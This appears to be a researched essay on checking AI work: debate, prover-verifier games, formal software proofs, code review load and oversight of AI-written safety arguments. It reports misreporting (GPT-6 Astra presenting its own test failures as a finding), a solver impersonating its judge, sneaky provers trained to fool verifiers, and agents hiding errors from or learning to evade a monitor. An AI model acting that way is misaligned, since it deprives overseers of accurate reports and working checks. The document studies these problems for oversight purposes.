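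Julian Michael, who has run earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 favours any method that makes the judge's verdicts more balanced. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected. On this measure, debate still beat consultancy by about 6 points for the first two pairs, but the third pair's gain of 2.3 points could be due to chance. Michael also said that because the critic is free to agree, the method is a grading aid and not a real debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version is not adversarial and said they want to train both kinds.

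According to Elasky and colleagues, AI critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but AI critics also invent problems. In a 2024 study of code by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, trained AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms. Castillo-Ramirez similarly confirmed the five mistakes that AI had flagged in published mathematics papers, but he did not compare this approach with a person or an AI system working alone.

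Debate has helped people judge claims about science and technology. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgments from five experiments. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange between AI systems and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while listening to a single AI adviser did not help. Initial accuracy was below 50% partly because the study deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic. Even after debate, participants were wrong about 42% of the time, only modestly better than guessing.

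### Prover–verifier games

Even a correct solution is of little use to an overseer who cannot check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. They used grade-school word problems with known answers and repeated two steps:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
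2. Train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.

The next verifier learns from a mix that includes the new solutions, so the sneaky prover has to make subtler mistakes. Ideally, the verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover and no wrong solution from the sneaky one.

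For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew long and, late in training, largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's while its accuracy improved. But the helpful prover solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy from the game a legibility tax.

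The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to notice, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may be flawed. If the result is right, the same training can produce both clearer solutions and more convincing false ones, so a developer would have to be sure which role the finished system plays.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, a translator, rewrites the solution without changing the answer so that a verifier can check it. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the older method reached only 22.3%. That comparison exaggerates the legibility tax, because Kirchner and colleagues lost much less accuracy with stronger models, and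 Kim and Lee think their prover may also have done worse because it had no space to reason before writing. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

A translator could help with the poor exposition that First Proof's referees complained about, but a clear proof can still prove the wrong statement. Both experiments also trained the models with known answers, which open problems do not have. Spending forty-five seconds on a school problem is also very different from spending several days on a research paper.

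### How large a gap can an overseer manage?

Kirchner and colleagues varied the gap between the overseer and the solver by changing the size of the verifier. Training worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover also worked poorly, perhaps because the sneaky prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

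The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge does not predict well whether the critic helps. On the coding problems, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% on its own and its judge solved 65.2%. The figures for the larger gpt-oss model and its judge were 67.7% and 59.0%, an almost identical gap. Yet debate raised the first judge's score by 14 points compared with consultancy and the second judge's by only 1.4. Elasky and colleagues found that, for a critic to help, it had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check its objections instead of summarising them. This pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on five pairs of models.

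A weaker judge may also need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Agreement is easier to follow than a debate, but if both advisers make the same mistake, the judge may never hear an objection.

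*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes how a weak checker failed on a simple word problem. Sara earns $4 each time she mows a lawn after the first four times, but a wrong solution counted $4 for every mowing. The checker quoted the condition word for word and then marked the solution as matching it. Models were checking their own work in this test, so the checker was no stronger than the solver.

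Harder problems produce similar mistakes. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a model with 36 billion parameters checked solutions to Olympiad problems. One solution showed that two polynomials are equal at a single point and then treated them as identical. For example, x² and x are equal at x = 1 but are different polynomials. Human annotators rejected the step, but the model accepted it. In another solution, the model missed that a proof by cases had left one out. These are unproved claims like those in First Proof, and a weak judge could not be expected to notice the missing case unless a critic named it.

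School mathematics is now too easy to reveal large gaps between oversight methods. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, three larger open models reached 96.9% on grade-school problems when each took a majority vote over four attempts. At least one of the four attempts was right 99.0% of the time, so a perfect judge could have added only 2.1 points. Outside mathematics, a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues measured oversight in four games. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight was most successful in debate when the gap in ability was fixed, but success declined in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

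### What mathematicians use in practice

None of the five collaborations described earlier used debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The closest parallel is *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a research harness in which one agent tries to solve each part of a problem and another tries to refute the solution. Its final verifier has to read the entire proof, even if it finds a fatal gap early, whereas a debate judge follows only one line of argument.

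Most other harnesses only look for errors. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system in which a verifier lists the critical errors and gaps in a solution, and the system then revises the solution. The system accepts a solution only after five clean checks. The developers found the verifier reliable but did not measure its error rate. Nie and colleagues tell OSVerify to report a gap in a step only if the proof depends on that step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods.

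Questioning a chatbot about its own proof is close to consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this is the usual situation when a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. In earlier experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Those consultants had instructions to defend the wrong answer half the time, which is a harsher test than an ordinary chat. Weinhold took a sensible precaution by using a fresh ChatGPT session to look for fatal flaws, since that session had no earlier answer to defend.

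Mathematicians have little reason to run debates themselves, because the method is mainly for training AI systems. A company could train a model with debate without its users noticing any difference. Debate spares the judge from checking every step, but mathematicians, unlike people in most fields, can have a kernel check them all. Debate could still help with questions a kernel cannot settle, such as whether a formal definition has its intended meaning. One system could defend the definition while the other looks for an object that it wrongly includes or leaves out. A mathematician could then check that object without reading the proof.

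## Which conditions for checking mathematics hold elsewhere

Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for checkers, even when the proofs are hard. Five conditions help:

1. People can state the claim exactly before anyone tries to establish it.
2. Checking costs less than producing.
3. The checker does not share the producer's mistakes.
4. Nobody has chosen the errors to mislead the checker.
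5. Nothing harmful happens while the checking goes on.

Some of these conditions don't always hold even in mathematics. A formal statement can differ from the intended one. It took First Proof's referees far more effort to review ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions than it took the model to write them. A draft about the Manin constant passed twelve AI checks despite containing a mistake. But a proof assistant's kernel makes formal proofs easy to check, and its rules do not depend on how the AI system reasons. Waiting is also fairly safe in mathematics, since a wrong manuscript does little harm beyond taking up its readers' time.

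### Proofs about software

Software is the closest case to mathematics. A processor's manual specifies what each instruction does, so people can prove theorems about programs much as they do about numbers. Until recently, this took too much work for most programs. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In the project it describes, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

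Each library already had fuzz tests, programs that feed it large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. Random testing cannot cover every input, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes. The team turned 239 of these tests into formal statements that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Because the tests existed before anyone planned to prove anything, Claude had little opportunity to choose claims that were easy to prove.

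Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

The proved statements cover only crashes and similar failures, so a library that returned the wrong answer every time could still pass. Code that none of the 239 tests reaches could contain any kind of bug. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor and a version of Linux that both behave as modelled. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code while the program runs) and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof covers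 the repaired program, not the version people already use. For some targets, the team wrote statements that it could not prove.

Bugs can also occur in software that a proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. The proof about zlib did not cover the runtime. Anthropic's team reduced this risk by proving theorems about complete compiled programs.

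The phrase "formally verified" can therefore mislead, and Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use it for many different things. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise some of the company's code in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the fixes but point out that a proof about a Lean model of the code does not show that the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model. Their company offers verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the zlib bug also shows that what a proof leaves out can matter a great deal.

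A specification can itself be tested. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. That description could be wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The remaining differences, about 850, turned out to be known edge cases.

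Checking such proofs can take people much less work than writing them would. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Google DeepMind that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read those in 130 hours. Lean's kernel checks the rest, which is 250 times as long.

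### Code that people have to read

Most software has no formal specification, and programmers check it by reading each other's proposed changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of all changes. The increase had several causes, and the study's main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

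Reviewing did not keep up with the total number of changes, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% as the total tripled, the number of these changes grew roughly ninefold.

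People also reviewed less carefully, or at least left written comments on a smaller share of changes, down from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people could do only a fixed amount of careful reviewing, however much code arrived.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did later fixes. He and colleagues treat these as coarse measures of quality. Developers can only reverse mistakes that somebody has noticed, and AI reviewers may overlook the same kinds of mistakes as the AI tools that wrote the code. So although the study shows that checking became the bottleneck, it leaves open whether more bugs got through.

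Delays also matter more here than in mathematics. Once a company merges a change, the code may run on its customers' data within hours. The company can restore the old version if someone finds a bug, but it cannot take back data that has leaked.

### Open-ended research

In open-ended research, people often can't say in advance what a good result would look like. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It graded the results against the standards it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

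In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then mistakenly reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If the models would have answered 80% of the questions correctly with enough room, and the blank runs were unrelated to difficulty, the measured score would be 0.78 × 80%, or about 62%. A reader who saw only that score would have no reason to doubt it. A known-answer test, such as a question the models had already solved, would probably have exposed the problem.

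The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. This fits the idea that checking is easier when people can state what they want, though AI developers also find it easier to train models on such tasks.

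In November Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. The models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A system with that preference can't reliably judge whether its work needs another draft, so the cycles of checking and revision that improve many AI-written proofs would be much less useful for these tasks.

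People therefore have to do the checking, and it can take nearly as long as doing the research. To find out whether a plan missed a better experiment, an expert may have to think of that experiment. Epoch could grade its models against work its staff do regularly, but someone overseeing AI research in a new field would also have to work out what standard to grade against.

### Errors that someone has chosen

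Nearly all the measured error rates for checkers come from honest mistakes, so they may not apply to an AI system that is trying to pass the check. Suppose a 100-page document contains one fatal error and a checker has time to read 20 pages. If the error is equally likely to be on any page, and the checker always recognises it, the chance of finding it is 20%. If the writer can predict which pages the checker will read and puts the error on another page, the chance falls to zero. If the checker instead chooses the pages at random after the writer has finished, the chance is 20% again, wherever the error is.

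A system that chooses its errors can get at least as many past a given checker as one that makes them at random. An overseer should therefore treat a detection rate measured on honest mistakes as a best case.

This matters even if an AI system has no plan to deceive. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to impersonate the judge, although nobody had asked it to cheat. A weaker version of the same problem arises whenever a system keeps trying until a checker approves.

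Proof assistants are better prepared than most checkers for malicious authors, because tools such as comparator are already designed to guard against them. But this protection depends on a formal statement that faithfully expresses the intended claim. If the AI system being checked also writes the specification, the kernel can confirm only that the work meets a standard the system set itself.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

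In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed using formal proofs to make AI systems safe. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

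For example, suppose an AI system controls the water in a tank that is 100 cm deep. It can add at most 3 cm a minute, and a simple program stops it from adding any when the level is above 90 cm. The world model is that water enters only through this inlet, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. A short proof shows that if the tank starts at 90 cm or less, the level can never rise above 93 cm, whatever the AI system decides. The proof holds even if nobody understands the AI system. But if the tank is outdoors and it rains for long enough, the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, because it assumes that water enters only through the inlet.

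Critics object that most of the physical world, like the rain, is hard to describe formally. There is no agreed formal definition of harm to a person, as there is of a prime number, and nobody has equations for how people will respond to advice. A proof about a poor model can even be dangerous if it makes people less careful.

Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact. In the tank example, we could allow for up to 1 cm of rain a minute and add a drain that removes 2 cm a minute whenever the level is above 90 cm. The highest possible level is 90 + 3 + 1 = 94 cm, since above 90 cm the level falls by at least 1 cm a minute. We would have to justify the 1 cm limit, but not predict the weather. A sensor could also compare the real level with the model and shut off the inlet if they differ. This works for a tank because it fills slowly, but it does not work for harm that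 is complete before anyone can measure it.

Another reply is that engineers have to prove a component correct only once, and can then use that guarantee as an assumption in proofs about other components. Chip designers already do something similar, although they mainly verify smaller parts formally and still test the whole design with random inputs.

The software proofs of 2026 have made cost a much weaker objection. They also have the same three components: a world model (the rules for a processor), a specification (a property such as forward secrecy) and a final check (the proof assistant's kernel). Models of computers are becoming more realistic too. A proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching, covers a machine with eight processor cores, interrupts and power cycles.

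But these successes do little to answer the objection about the physical world. Engineers build processors to follow a published description, so a formal model has something definite to match. There is no such description for the weather or a company's customers. The 2026 proofs are also about ordinary programs, not the neural networks inside AI systems. Part of the proposal is still useful, because a company can let an AI system write software and demand a proof about the software without proving anything about the AI system.

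### Forty expert hours on a safety argument

Many safety claims will mix parts that people can test with parts that need judgement. Suppose an AI system has written a 50-page argument that a company can let a coding agent merge its own changes, because a monitoring program will block nearly all the dangerous ones. The company has 40 hours of expert time to check the argument. It does not let the agent merge anything until the check is over, so a slow review does no harm. One reasonable division of the time is:

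| Task | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the claim | 10 | 25% |
| Known-answer tests | 12 | 30% |
| AI error search | 6 | 15% |
| Close reading | 12 | 30% |

The experts should fix the claim before they read the argument, so that its wording does not influence theirs. "Nearly all the dangerous ones" is too vague to check. A better version is that, among the kinds of change the agent makes, the monitor blocks at least 95% of those that would expose customer data, before any of them runs. The experts also need examples of changes that count as dangerous and changes that only look dangerous. Spending ten hours on these few paragraphs is justified because a mistake here would waste the other thirty. Mathematicians missed errors when they reviewed the formal statements from the *Annals*, even though those claims were much easier to make exact.

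For the known-answer tests, the experts write dangerous changes themselves and see whether the monitor blocks them. A monitor with a true blocking rate of 95% would block 59 independent test changes in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 blocks without a miss would be good evidence that the rate is at least 95%. At ten minutes each, 59 changes take almost ten hours. The experts spend the other two hours checking the test software with cases whose results are certain, to avoid a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's. A test that allows one miss would need 93 changes and about 15 and a half hours.

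Testing comes before reading because a clear failure can end the review early. If the monitor misses ten of the 59 changes, the company can send the argument back with 18 hours unused.

The AI error search gets the smallest share of hours because computers do most of the searching and leave the experts only to confirm or dismiss the objections. At 15 minutes per objection, the experts can check 24. GPT-6 Astra listed about 15 issues per paper on MathErrataBench, so two models could raise enough objections to fill the time. The models should come from different developers, and neither should be the one that wrote the argument. Extra hours would probably help more elsewhere, because adding models does not catch the errors that all of them miss.

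That leaves 12 hours for close reading. At 20 pages per eight-hour day, the experts can read 30 of the 50 pages. They should spend eight hours on the 20 pages that matter most to the conclusion and four hours on 10 pages drawn at random from the other 30. If a fatal error is on one of those other 30 pages, the random draw has a one in three chance of including it, even if the writer tried to hide it where nobody would look.

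Close reading gets as much time as testing because testing cannot show whether the 59 changes resemble the ones the agent would really make, and the results depend on that. If the agent has learned what the monitor looks for, its dangerous changes may be much harder to block than those 59. Only someone who understands both the agent and the monitor can judge whether the argument deals with this possibility.

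These shares are a judgement, and a different claim would need different ones. If the company had reason to think the AI system was writing to win approval, the experts should move a few hours from the AI search to tests they design without AI help and keep secret until the argument is final. If the claim were only that the monitor never crashes, a proof assistant could do most of the checking, and the experts could spend most of their time on the specification.
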